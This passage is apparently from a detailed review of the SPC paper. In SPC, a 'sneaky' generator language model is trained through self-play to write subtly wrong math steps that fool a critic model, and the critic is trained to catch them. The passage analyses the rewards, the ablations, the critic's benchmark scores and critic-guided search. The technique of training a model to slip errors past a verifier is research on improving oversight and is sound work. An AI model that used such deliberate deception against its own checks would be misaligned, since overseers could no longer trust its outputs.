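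R is the reward, +1 or −1, and b is the baseline, the average reward of all samples. Subtracting b makes the training depend on whether an output did better or worse than average. Without it, most of the training for a generator that earns −1 more than nine times in ten would make its own outputs less probable.

The remaining term is the penalty for drifting from π₀, the model before self-play. Implementations commonly estimate it separately for each output as the logarithm of π / π₀. With β = 0.1, an output that has become 7.4 times as probable as under π₀ has a log ratio of 2, which subtracts 0.2 from its advantage. The penalty grows as training makes an output more probable, which reduces the incentive to raise its probability further.

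Chen and colleagues also add a supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.15 to keep training stable. They do not say which examples it uses. Their other settings are below. The batch size is the number of samples used for each model update, and the learning rate scales the size of the update.

| | Preparation | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's samples | 21,800 | 6,400 in round 1, 6,800 in round 2 |
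| Generator's samples | 13,000 | 6,000 in each round |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000002 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight of the supervised loss | 1 | 0.15 |

Self-play involves little training. One pass over the critic's 13,200 samples takes about 206 updates, whereas the three passes in its preparation took about 1,000 updates at a higher learning rate.

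For the second round, Chen and colleagues merge the data from both rounds and train Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 on it, rather than continuing from the first round's models. This gives Sneaky-2 and Critic-2, so Critic-2 is trained on twice as much data as Critic-1. The critiques in the second round's data also come from Critic-0, because of how opponents are chosen, so π_old and π₀ are the same model for the critic throughout.

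### How much does each result count?

The generator's 6,000 samples in each round consist of 2,000 rewrites that failed the completion check, 2,000 valid sneaky steps that the critic caught, and 2,000 that it accepted. The average reward is

b = (−1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = −1/3.

Before the KL penalty, a win therefore has an advantage of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and a loss of either kind has an advantage of −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. Each win counts twice as much as each loss, but there are twice as many losses, so wins and losses carry the same total weight.

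Half of the critic's samples are correct critiques and half are incorrect, so the average reward is 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

Choosing equal numbers of each outcome changes the generator's training considerably. Out of 1,000 rewrites by Sneaky-0, about 785 would fail the check, 171 would be valid but caught, and 44 would win. Training on those proportions would have set the baseline at −0.91. A win would then have counted +1.91 and a loss only −0.09, so most of the computation would have gone into samples with almost no effect. Failed rewrites would also have outnumbered caught ones by more than four to one, whereas equal numbers give hiding errors as much weight in training as making real ones.

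*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes AsymRE, a method that deliberately lowers the baseline so that good outputs get larger advantages and contribute more to the update. SPC uses the plain average as its baseline, so the generator's wins get no extra weight as a group. Individual wins get larger advantages only because wins are in the minority.

### Should a model train on its losses?

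Training a model against bad outputs is riskier than training it on good ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses the simplest case, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no correction for the age of the data. Training on a good output has a natural limit, because its probability can't exceed 1. But each halving of a bad output's probability improves the objective by the same amount, however rare the output already is, so the model keeps changing and may eventually break down. Stopping early, subtracting a baseline and adding a KL penalty all help, but they work by partly ignoring the bad outputs, which limits what the model can learn from them.

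SPC's ratio also limits the influence of bad outputs, because π / π_old shrinks towards zero as they become less probable. But good outputs gain influence as they become more probable, so the KL penalty and the supervised loss are still needed to limit how far the model changes.

The ratio may not be enough, because Cheng and colleagues also used one and found that negative advantages could still make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability. They then trained each role only on the games it had won. The resulting models kept improving on reasoning tests over three rounds, so a self-play method can work without training on lost games. The instability may arise because making a bad output less probable must make other outputs more probable, and nothing in the data ensures that those are better.

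SPC keeps the losses, and a test on the generator suggests that at least some are useful. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Sneaky-1 without the rewrites that had failed the completion check. Its training samples were therefore all valid sneaky steps, and the reward depended only on whether the critic had accepted them.

| Generator | Attack success rate | Win rate against Critic-0 | Win rate against Critic-1 |
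|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaky-0, before play | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| Sneaky-1, trained with failed rewrites | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| Sneaky-1, trained without them | 12.1% | 19.6% | 8.7% |

Without the solver's signal, attack success fell to 12.1%, well below its level before any self-play. This is likely because the easiest way to escape the critic is to write a correct step. When the training data rewards steps only for escaping the critic, the generator can learn to make smaller and smaller changes, since harmless changes aren't treated as failures.

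More surprisingly, this generator didn't become better at fooling the critic either. Its win rate against Critic-0 was 19.6%, slightly lower than Sneaky-0's. But the win rate counts only rewrites that pass the check. If most of the subtle attempts became harmless, the rewrites that still passed may have been the cruder errors, which are easier to catch. Chen and colleagues do not show examples that would confirm this.

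They conclude that the generator needs rewards from both the solver and the critic. The test supports only the part about the solver. They report no comparable test in which the generator is rewarded for every valid step, whether or not the critic catches it, so the only support for including the critic's signal is the reasoning behind the game. They also don't try training on wins alone, which would show whether SPC needs the losses or only needs to avoid training on the wrong selection of them.

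### Two critiques of the same step

The critic can give different verdicts on the same step, because a language model usually samples its words at random from its predicted probabilities. Chen and colleagues use this variation by having the critic write four critiques of each valid sneaky step. When some of the verdicts are right and others wrong, they pair one of each. In the base-4 example, one critique might compare 11121 with the digits found earlier and reject the step, while another might approve the method without checking the digits.

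The right and wrong critiques in each pair respond to the same input, so they differ only in what the critic wrote. Training raises the probability of the right critique and lowers that of the wrong one. The effects on much of their shared content, such as the summary of the solution so far, roughly cancel out, so training acts mostly on the words that separate a right judgement from a wrong one. If the right critiques came from easy problems and the wrong ones from hard problems, training would also act partly on differences between the problems.

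Critic-1 reached 76.8% accuracy on ProcessBench with paired critiques and 75.0% without them. Critic-0 had started at 70.8%, so most of the first-round improvement didn't depend on pairing. The 1.8-point gap corresponds to roughly 60 of the 3,400 test steps, and Chen and colleagues do not report repeated training runs that would show how much the result varies by chance.

Pairing also changes which steps the critic learns from. If the critic catches an error with probability q, the probability that four independent critiques include both right and wrong verdicts is 1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴. This is 88% when q is 50%, but 19% when q is 5% or 95%. The pairs therefore come mostly from errors that the critic catches some of the time. This probably helps, since it leaves out many errors the critic already catches reliably. But it also means the test cannot separate the benefit of comparing two critiques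 from that of choosing better steps.

Training only on pairs would also exclude the errors that the critic never catches, because all four critiques are wrong and there is no correct one to pair them with. These are the errors the critic most needs to learn, and they are also the generator's most successful ones. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they used unpaired critiques for these steps, or how they score the generator when the four verdicts disagree.

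## How much better did the critic become from round to round, and why?

Chen and colleagues tested the critic from each round on human-labelled steps, so the scores do not depend on the completion check used to label the critic's training data. Over two rounds of play, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on ProcessBench, 4.8 on PRM800K and 5.6 on DeltaBench. Most of the ProcessBench gain came in the first round, when the generator had not yet learned anything from the game.

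### The test and the scores

Chen and colleagues removed every step after the one being judged, because they want a critic that stops a solver at a wrong step instead of reviewing a finished solution. The test sets contain 3,400 steps from ProcessBench, 2,682 from PRM800K (the 1,341 pairs) and 1,542 from DeltaBench. Half the steps in each set are correct, so a critic that guesses at random or rejects every step scores about 50%.

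| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 62.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.2 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 63.4 | 54.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 69.3 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
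| Critic-0 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Critic-1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Critic-2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K is the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. The six models below it received the same prompt as the critic.

The critic started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and preparation on human-labelled steps improved it more than play did. Preparation added 8.0 points on ProcessBench, 18.2 on PRM800K and 6.7 on DeltaBench. Part of that gain probably came from learning the role and the answer format, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of preparation. Still, play improved a critic that already worked, and there is no test of play without preparation.

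Critic-2 has the highest score on all three test sets, leading the runner-up by 2.5 points on ProcessBench, 2.2 on PRM800K and 2.0 on DeltaBench. The runner-up on ProcessBench is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which drafted the critiques used to prepare the critic. Critic-0 scored 4.4 points below this model, so the critic overtook it through self-play. On the other two sets, the runner-up is the PRM trained on human labels.

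Chen and colleagues compare their critic with only a few models, though. Reasoning models tend to make better critics, but the only one in the comparison is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their claim to the best performance "among all models" therefore applies only to the models in the table.

A critic can also score well for the wrong reason more easily on ProcessBench than on PRM800K. In ProcessBench, the correct and wrong steps mostly come from different solutions, often to different problems. Solvers make more mistakes on hard problems, so a critic could beat 50% by rejecting steps from hard problems, without finding any errors. The PRM800K pairs rule this out, because both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution. Several models do much worse on the pairs. Math-Shepherd falls from 62.1% to 50.0%, which is chance level, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct falls from 69.3% to 59.0%. Subtler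 errors in PRM800K could also explain these drops, but the critic's 4.8-point gain there is probably the safer estimate of how much it learned about errors.

### Errors caught and false alarms

Each score in the table is the average of two recalls, so a critic that is useless in practice can still get a middling score. On DeltaBench, Math-Shepherd rejected 98.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 7.7% of the correct ones, for an average of 53.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b) for recalls a and b, which is 14.3% for Math-Shepherd.

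They give both recalls for PRM800K and DeltaBench but not for ProcessBench.

| Critic | PRM800K, correct steps accepted | PRM800K, wrong steps rejected | DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | DeltaBench, wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Critic-1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Critic-2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, the critic became worse at catching errors. Critic-0 caught about 493 of the 771 wrong steps and Critic-2 about 407. Its score rose because false alarms fell by twice as much, from about 417 of the 771 correct steps to about 245. On PRM800K, recall rose over the two rounds by 7.0 points on correct steps and 2.7 points on erroneous steps, so most of the gain there also came from fewer false alarms.

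Critic-2 raises far fewer false alarms than Critic-0 but catches slightly fewer errors. Suppose that 10 of every 100 steps in a long solution are wrong. At its DeltaBench rates, Critic-0 would reject about 6 of the wrong steps and 49 of the correct ones, so nearly nine in ten of its rejections would be mistaken. Critic-2 would reject about 5 wrong steps and 29 correct ones. That is a clear improvement for a solver that has to rewrite every rejected step, but not for someone who wants to find as many errors as possible, since Critic-2 misses nearly half of them.

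A critic can also gain recall on wrong steps and lose it on correct steps, or the reverse, without getting better at mathematics. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to control how strict a model is about steps by steering its internal states while it runs. So it helps to measure a critic's strictness separately from its ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

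Signal detection theory offers a simple way to do this. Imagine that the critic gives each step a level of suspicion and rejects the steps above some cut-off. Suspicion is higher on average for wrong steps, but the two groups overlap. Moving the cut-off raises one recall and lowers the other, while a better critic has a larger distance between the groups. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, this distance, measured in standard deviations, is

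z(recall on correct steps) + z(recall on erroneous steps),

where z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A critic that guesses gets 0 however strict it is, and one with both recalls at 84% gets 2.

| Critic | Separation on PRM800K | Separation on DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Critic-1 | 1.32 | 0.46 |
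| Critic-2 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

The critic got better at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones, even on DeltaBench, where it caught fewer errors. The separation between the two grew by about 0.2 in the first round and 0.08 in the second on both DeltaBench and PRM800K. Yet accuracy on PRM800K rose more in the second round (3.0 points) than in the first (1.8). Critic-1 had become too strict on PRM800K, rejecting four in ten correct steps, and much of the second round's accuracy gain came from reducing that strictness.

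The same calculation casts doubt on the critic's lead over the PRM trained on human labels. On DeltaBench, that PRM accepted 90.1% of the correct steps and caught 26.8% of the wrong ones, which gives a separation of 0.67, higher than Critic-2's 0.54. A PRM produces scores, and the researcher chooses the cut-off below which a step is rejected. With a stricter cut-off, this PRM might well have beaten Critic-2's 60.5%. Chen and colleagues do not report the cut-off they used. The bell-curve assumption is rough, and unreliable when a recall is close to 0 or 100%, so this result is a reason to test other cut-offs but does not prove that the PRM is better. On PRM800K, where the PRM's recalls were balanced, its separation is 1.26 and Critic-2 keeps its lead.

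Chen and colleagues show one example of what improved. One step in a ProcessBench solution is the claim that two expressions do not match. Critic-0 accepted the step, but Critic-2 rejected it as a logical error because one expression could be substituted for the other. The game should produce this kind of change, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

### The first round

The critic gained 6.9 points on ProcessBench, 6.0 of them in the first round. In that round, Critic-0 played against Sneaky-0, which had not yet been trained to beat a critic, so that round's data would have been the same even if the generator had never learned from the game.

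The first round used the results of play to choose its training data. Half of the critiques were wrong, so the critic trained heavily on steps it had trouble with. This familiar training method needs a supply of planted errors with reliable labels, but not an improving opponent. The first round is good evidence that Sneaky-0's filtered errors are useful training data, but it doesn't show that having the generator and critic improve against each other helps.

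Some of the gain may not depend on planted errors either. Before self-play, the critic had trained only on PRM800K's solutions, which all come from one model. Self-play added steps by Llama and Qwen solvers, many of them correct. Learning that steps in a slightly different style are usually fine would reduce false alarms. The results on the three test sets fit this explanation fairly well. The first-round gain was largest on ProcessBench (6.0 points), whose solutions come from Llama and Qwen models, and smallest on PRM800K (1.8 points), whose style the critic had already trained on.

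The DeltaBench results also fit. The benchmark's solutions are long, with false starts and second thoughts. Critic-0 rejected more than half of their correct steps, while Critic-1 accepted 68.4%. The training solutions were short, so the critic did not learn to accept these steps from examples of long reasoning. It may just have become less suspicious of unfamiliar writing, which would also explain why it missed more errors on DeltaBench. But this can't be the full explanation, because the same training made the critic stricter on PRM800K. Researchers could find out how much the planted errors contributed by training a critic on the same correct steps, with the solvers' own mistakes in place of the planted ones.

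The critic's first round of training carried over to a generator it had not trained against. In the game, Critic-0 accepted 32.5% of Sneaky-1's valid sneaky steps, while Critic-1 accepted only 13.2%. Some of this improvement may come from Critic-1 rejecting more steps in general. Its 86.8% recall on Sneaky-1's errors is close to its 86.1% on the errors in PRM800K, where it also rejected many correct steps. Chen and colleagues do not report how many correct steps it accepted in the game.

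### The second round

Only the second round used errors from a generator that had itself learned through self-play, Sneaky-1, to train the critic. Critic-0 trained on the data from both rounds to become Critic-2, and accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 76.8% to 77.7%.

A gain this small could easily be chance. For an accuracy p measured on n independent steps, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

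With p = 0.777 and n = 3,400, the standard error of a single score is about 0.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 1.0 points if they were independent. Both critics judged the same steps, which reduces this error by an amount that depends on how often they disagree. If they disagreed on 15% of the steps, it would be about 0.7 points, and the 0.9-point gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. The first round's 6.0-point gain would be far beyond chance on any reasonable assumption. These figures leave out the variation between training runs.

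The ProcessBench score is a plain average of four parts, and the gain looks weaker still when split up.

| Part of ProcessBench | Critic-0 | Critic-1 | Critic-2 | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 82.0 | 84.2 | +4.0 | +2.2 |
| MATH | 74.1 | 80.3 | 80.8 | +6.2 | +0.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 67.8 | 74.8 | 76.5 | +7.0 | +1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 63.2 | 70.3 | 69.2 | +7.1 | −1.1 |

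In the first round, the critic improved most on the hardest problems. In the second, it improved most on grade-school problems and became slightly worse on Omni-MATH. *NCV* (2025) reports that ProcessBench has 400 solutions from GSM8K, the grade-school source, and 1,000 from each of the other three sources. If the test steps have the same proportions, the three critics score 69.5%, 75.9% and 76.5% when each part is weighted by its size, so the second round adds only 0.6 points.

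The strongest evidence that the second round helped is the 3.0-point gain on PRM800K. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so the choice of test steps alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Most of it may come from correcting Critic-1's strictness, since the separation grew by only 0.08, about one standard error for the difference between two independent measurements. The 1.7-point gain on DeltaBench is also about one standard error. Scores improved on all three sets, which suggests that the second round helped a little.

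Even if the gain is real, the trained generator may not have caused it, because the second round also doubled the critic's data, from 6,400 critiques to 13,200. More data from Sneaky-0 might have helped as much. The missing control is a critic trained on 13,200 critiques from games in which the generator stays fixed at Sneaky-0. If that critic also reached 77.7%, training the generator would have added nothing. If it stayed near 76.8%, that would be some evidence that harder errors help, though detecting such a small difference would take several training runs.

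Sneaky-1's errors may have added little to the first round's training data. Its win rate was 12 points higher than Sneaky-0's against Critic-0, the opponent it had trained to beat, but only 1 point higher against Critic-1. Sneaky-1 seems to have learned to exploit weaknesses of Critic-0 that the first round's data was already enough to fix.

Self-play also ended early for a method based on continual improvement. Chen and colleagues trained a Sneaky-2 but report no critic trained on its errors. The NeurIPS version has the same detection scores as the preprint and adds no third round. Chen and colleagues released Critic-0, Critic-2 and the three test sets, so others can check the total gain and calculate the missing recalls on ProcessBench. They did not release Critic-1, so measuring each round's gain separately would require training it again.

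### A stronger opponent made the critic worse

In the second round, Chen and colleagues first had the latest generator, Sneaky-1, play the latest critic, Critic-1, and mixed the new data with the round 1 data. Accuracy on ProcessBench fell to 72.0%, which wiped out most of the first round's gain. They then had Sneaky-1 play the older Critic-0 instead and used the data from those games to train Critic-2.

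| Training data | Generator's win rate in the new games | Accuracy with paired critiques | Accuracy without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | no new games | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Round 1, plus Sneaky-1 against Critic-1 | 13.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| Round 1, plus Sneaky-1 against Critic-0 | 32.5% | 77.7% | not reported |

The fall is too large to be noise in the test. It also happened in a run without paired critiques, so it is probably not a fluke of one training run. The choice of opponent therefore mattered much more than having a second round.

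Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the games were unbalanced. Critic-1 won 87% of them, so it may have learned little. They also suggest overfitting as a possible cause. The imbalance explanation is plausible, but it has weaknesses. The training data always contains equal numbers of right and wrong critiques, so a one-sided game makes wrong critiques harder to collect but no rarer in training. Sneaky-0 also won only 20.6% of its games against Critic-0, yet those games gave the critic its largest gain. And learning little from the games would not obviously make the critic worse.

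Wrong labels might explain the damage better. When the completion check passes a step that is true but useless, the game penalises the critic for rightly accepting it. Suppose that 3 of every 100 valid sneaky steps are correct and that both critics accept them. Critic-0 accepts 32.5 of Sneaky-1's 100 steps, so about 9% of its apparent mistakes are correct verdicts. Critic-1 accepts only 13.2, so the share rises to about 23%. As the critic improves, labelling errors make up more of its apparent mistakes, and selecting equal numbers of right and wrong critiques concentrates these errors in the training data.

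The figure of 3 in 100 is only an illustration, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If wrong labels caused the fall, the 72.0% critic should reject more correct steps than Critic-1, and removing doubtful labels should prevent most of the fall. Cleaner labels should make little difference if the cause was balance. Chen and colleagues do not report the two recalls for this critic.

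The two versions of round 2 may also differ in more than the opponent. Chen and colleagues do not say which critic they trained in the version that failed. If they continued from Critic-1, it would have trained on the first round's data a second time, which would fit their suggestion of overfitting. If they restarted from Critic-0, half of the critiques would have come from a different model, and the correction for old data would have had to make a larger adjustment.

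Whatever the cause, the result casts some doubt on the idea that two models can keep improving by playing against each other. SPC worked when the critic in the games stayed fixed at Critic-0, but this setup cannot continue for many rounds, because the generator will increasingly learn to exploit mistakes that the current critic no longer makes.

### Where ProcessBench stands now

SPC's 77.7% is not comparable to the F1 scores that other papers report for ProcessBench. Those scores come from the standard task of finding the first error in a whole solution, and are the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and error-free solutions.

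The standard task is much harder than judging one step. Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others. It would score 90% on the test by Chen and colleagues. To pass an error-free solution of eight steps, it must accept all eight, and the chance of that is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To locate an error in the fifth step, it must accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Its F1 on such solutions would be about 50. Real verdicts within a solution are not independent, so no simple formula converts one score into the other.

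Three models have scores on both scales. The F1 scores come from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a PRM that writes an analysis of each step.

| Model | Accuracy on single steps | Standard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 62.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.7 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 61.9 |

The last two models are 0.4 points apart on one scale and 5.4 on the other. The standard task also lets a model use the later steps, which can help. In an experiment with GPRM, showing the model later steps cut the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. Chen and colleagues report no F1 for SPC, so SPC can't be placed in the published rankings.

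OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, still has the highest F1 in the GPRM comparison, at 87.9. GPRM's 14-billion-parameter version scores 75.8. *FlexiVe*, built on a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters, comes close to o1-mini, averaging 86.3 over the four parts listed in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores 78.3 in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

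Scores vary widely among models closer to SPC in size. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists ActPRM, a PRM with seven billion parameters, at 76.0. Two models of the same size that write critiques, StepWiser and RL Tango, score 61.9 and 43.9. Human or other careful step labels still seem to matter for this task. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) draws that conclusion because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, leads, and a PRM trained on automatically guessed labels scores very low.

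These tables leave out most of the strongest models of 2026, so o1-mini's score is probably not the limit of what current models can do. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, already described ProcessBench as saturated. Most of the newer open models they tested, each with a majority vote over eight attempts, scored an F1 above 90 at detecting whether a solution contained an error. Finding the exact step was harder. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.3 on that task, compared with 94.2 for detecting an error. Wu and colleagues calculate F1 from precision and recall on the error-free solutions, so these figures are not comparable with o1-mini's 87.9. They attribute the saturation to the solutions in ProcessBench, which come from models without long reasoning and contain more elementary errors than newer models make.

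## How much does the critic help when it guides a solver's search?

A critic that finds errors helps a solver only if the solver can then write a better step. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the critic check each step while the solver was working. On MATH500, these checks raised scores about as much as a majority vote over five solutions, and combining the two raised scores more than either did alone. The gains on AIME 2024 are small enough to be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal computation.

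### The search procedure

The search builds one solution at a time:

1. The solver reads the problem and the steps so far, and writes until it produces a blank line. That text is the next step.
2. The critic judges the new step.
3. If the verdict is "correct", the step joins the solution. If it is "incorrect", the solver writes the step again from the same point.
4. After five rejected attempts, the search moves on anyway.
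5. The cycle repeats until the solver gives a final answer.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether the first attempt counts towards the five, or which attempt stays in the solution when the critic rejects them all.

Splitting a solution at blank lines is simple, but a blank line can fall in the middle of an argument and leave the critic with a fragment. *StepWiser* (2025) describes dividing reasoning into steps as a difficult problem in itself. It instead starts a new step when the purpose of the reasoning changes, such as when the solver moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

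A PRM normally scores a solution after the solver has finished it. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3, the solver still writes seven more steps, and Chen and colleagues argue that the scores of those later steps are unreliable. Their search can stop at step 3 and try again. However, it never returns to a step the critic has accepted, so if the critic misses the error at step 3, the error stays. A judge that compares finished solutions can still choose a different one. The critic is also less prepared to judge the steps after a missed error, because during self-play the steps before the one it judged came from solutions with the right final answer.

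It is unclear whether the solver receives the critique. The paper says only that the solver must regenerate the step, and the README that Chen and colleagues published with their code explains how to train and test the critic but not how to run the search. The critic is only a filter if the solver doesn't receive the critique. A solver that does receive it might copy a correction, such as 1121 for 11121, and some of the improvement would then come from the critic's own ability to solve problems. The paper's wording fits a filter better, and the calculations below assume that the critic is one.

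### An example with independent attempts

Suppose 10% of the steps a solver proposes are wrong and each attempt is independent of the last. On the PRM800K test pairs, Critic-2 accepted 74.8% of correct steps and rejected 76.9% of wrong ones. At those rates, Critic-2 would sort 1,000 proposed steps as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 673 | 227 | 900 |
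| Wrong steps | 23 | 77 | 100 |
| All steps | 696 | 304 | 1,000 |

About three in four rejections are false alarms (227 of 304), but only 3.3% of accepted steps are wrong (23 of 696), down from 10%. The chance that ten steps are all correct rises from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to about 71% (0.967¹⁰).

The false alarms do little harm here beyond using extra computation, because the solver tries again and its next attempt is as likely to be correct as the last. Each accepted step takes 1/0.696, or about 1.44, attempts on average, so a ten-step solution takes about 14 attempts and as many critiques. The limit of five attempts hardly matters, since the critic would reject five in a row only about 0.3% of the time.

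What counts in this calculation is how much more readily the critic accepts a correct step than a wrong one. The search multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by

(1 − recall on erroneous steps) / (recall on correct steps).

For Critic-2 this is 0.231/0.748, or about 0.31. The table gives the results for the other critics, still with 10% wrong steps and without the limit on attempts.

| Critic | Recalls measured on | Wrong steps among those accepted | Chance of ten correct steps | Attempts per accepted step |
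|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 35% | 1 |
| Critic-0 | PRM800K | 4.1% | 66% | 1.57 |
| Critic-1 | PRM800K | 2.5% | 77% | 1.82 |
| Critic-2 | PRM800K | 3.3% | 71% | 1.44 |
| Critic-2 | DeltaBench | 7.1% | 48% | 1.51 |

Critic-1 guides the search better than Critic-2, even though it was 3 points less accurate on PRM800K. Critic-1 is stricter, which helps when the search can always try again. So the accuracy Chen and colleagues used to compare their critics is not quite the right measure for choosing one to guide a search.

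Critic-0 would also provide most of the benefit before any self-play. Chen and colleagues report no search results for Critic-0 or Critic-1, so their figures cannot show how much of the benefit to solvers comes from self-play and how much from the initial training on human labels.

### Why the real gains are smaller

Real attempts are not independent. A solver that misreads a condition will probably misread it again, in which case rejecting the step doesn't help. Suppose half of the wrong steps in the example come from points where every attempt is wrong (5% of all points), and the rest occur at random. The chance of ten correct steps then rises from 35% to only about 50%, even with a critic as good as Critic-2.

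The critic also tends to miss the same mistake each time it sees it. In a search of this kind, the chance that a particular step ends up in the solution is proportional to

P(step) × A(step),

where P is the chance that the solver writes the step and A is the chance that the critic accepts it. The critic can only reweight what the solver already writes. Suppose the solver makes one particular mistake in 60% of its attempts, and the critic always accepts it while accepting correct versions 74.8% of the time. The mistake then gets a weight of 0.6 and the correct versions 0.4 × 0.748, or about 0.3. Two thirds of the accepted steps are now wrong, so the search has made this error more likely.

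A solution can also fail without containing a wrong step. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, which studies a similar search, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a solver may restate the problem or list its conditions without making progress. Such steps are correct, so a judge of correctness accepts them. Their search therefore gives each step two scores between 0 and 1. The first is for whether the step is correct. The second, which has no equivalent in SPC, is for how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from there. In its basic setting, the search accepts a step with a probability equal to the product of the two scores.

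Fadeeva and colleagues also allow five attempts per step, and in their basic setting the search rejected all five at about 46% of steps. The chance of acceptance probably varies, with some points in a solution close to hopeless and others easy. If it were the same for every attempt, it would be only 14%. Their search also rejects steps with poor prospects, so SPC should reach its limit less often, but 46% is far enough above the 0.3% in the example to suggest that repeated rejection is a real problem. Chen and colleagues do not report how often it happens in SPC.

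### Results on MATH500

Chen and colleagues tested the search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The PRMs in the comparison either ranked finished solutions or contributed their scores to a vote. Every voting method used five solutions. The table gives the percentage of the 500 problems solved.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled R1, 7B |
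|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 47.0 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
| Self-consistency | 55.6 | 82.0 | 92.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 52.4 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 54.6 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| SPC | 54.5 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| Self-consistency + Math-Shepherd | 53.6 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| Self-consistency + Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 60.4 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| Self-consistency + SPC | 62.8 | 85.2 | 94.0 |

The critic alone added 7.5, 5.0 and 4.6 points. These gains are useful but much smaller than they would be if attempts were independent. If a solution has ten steps and is right only when all of them are, Llama's score of 47.0% means about 7% of its steps are wrong. Critic-2's recalls on PRM800K would then raise the score to about 79%, but the actual score was 54.5%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-32B predicts 93%, and the actual score was 83.0%. Llama therefore got roughly a quarter of the predicted gain,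 and Qwen got roughly a third.

Self-consistency, which uses no critic, added 8.6, 4.0 and 4.5 points. Its score is within about a point of the critic-guided score for every solver. With 500 problems, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither method is clearly better.

The combination runs the guided search five times and takes a majority vote. It was the best method for all three solvers, beating plain voting by 7.2, 3.2 and 1.8 points, but it also used the most computation. For Llama, the critic alone gained 7.5 points and voting alone gained 8.6, while the combination gained 15.8, almost the sum of the two. This suggests that, at least for the weakest solver, the critic does more than remove random slips that a vote would outweigh anyway. The gains overlap more for the two stronger solvers. For each of them, the separate gains total about 9 points, but the combination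 gained 7.2 and 6.3.

The advantage over the PRM trained on human labels is smaller. With voting, SPC solved 12 more problems than that PRM for Llama, 3 more for Qwen and 11 more for the distilled R1 model. All three differences favour SPC, which is some evidence that it helps more, but the Qwen difference is weak evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues averaged at least three runs for the methods without voting, but do not say how many runs they made with voting.

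The PRM results also show that a judge can lower accuracy. Adding Math-Shepherd's scores to the vote made it less accurate for every solver. For the distilled R1 model, choosing a solution with the human-labelled PRM gave 84.2%, below the 87.7% the solver reached with no judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, explains that extra samples help only if the judge's ranking correlates with correctness, because a weak judge may pick a confidently wrong answer from a larger set. SPC avoided this problem on MATH500, even with a reasoning model whose style was new to its critic.

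### Results on AIME 2024

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the results are much less clear.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
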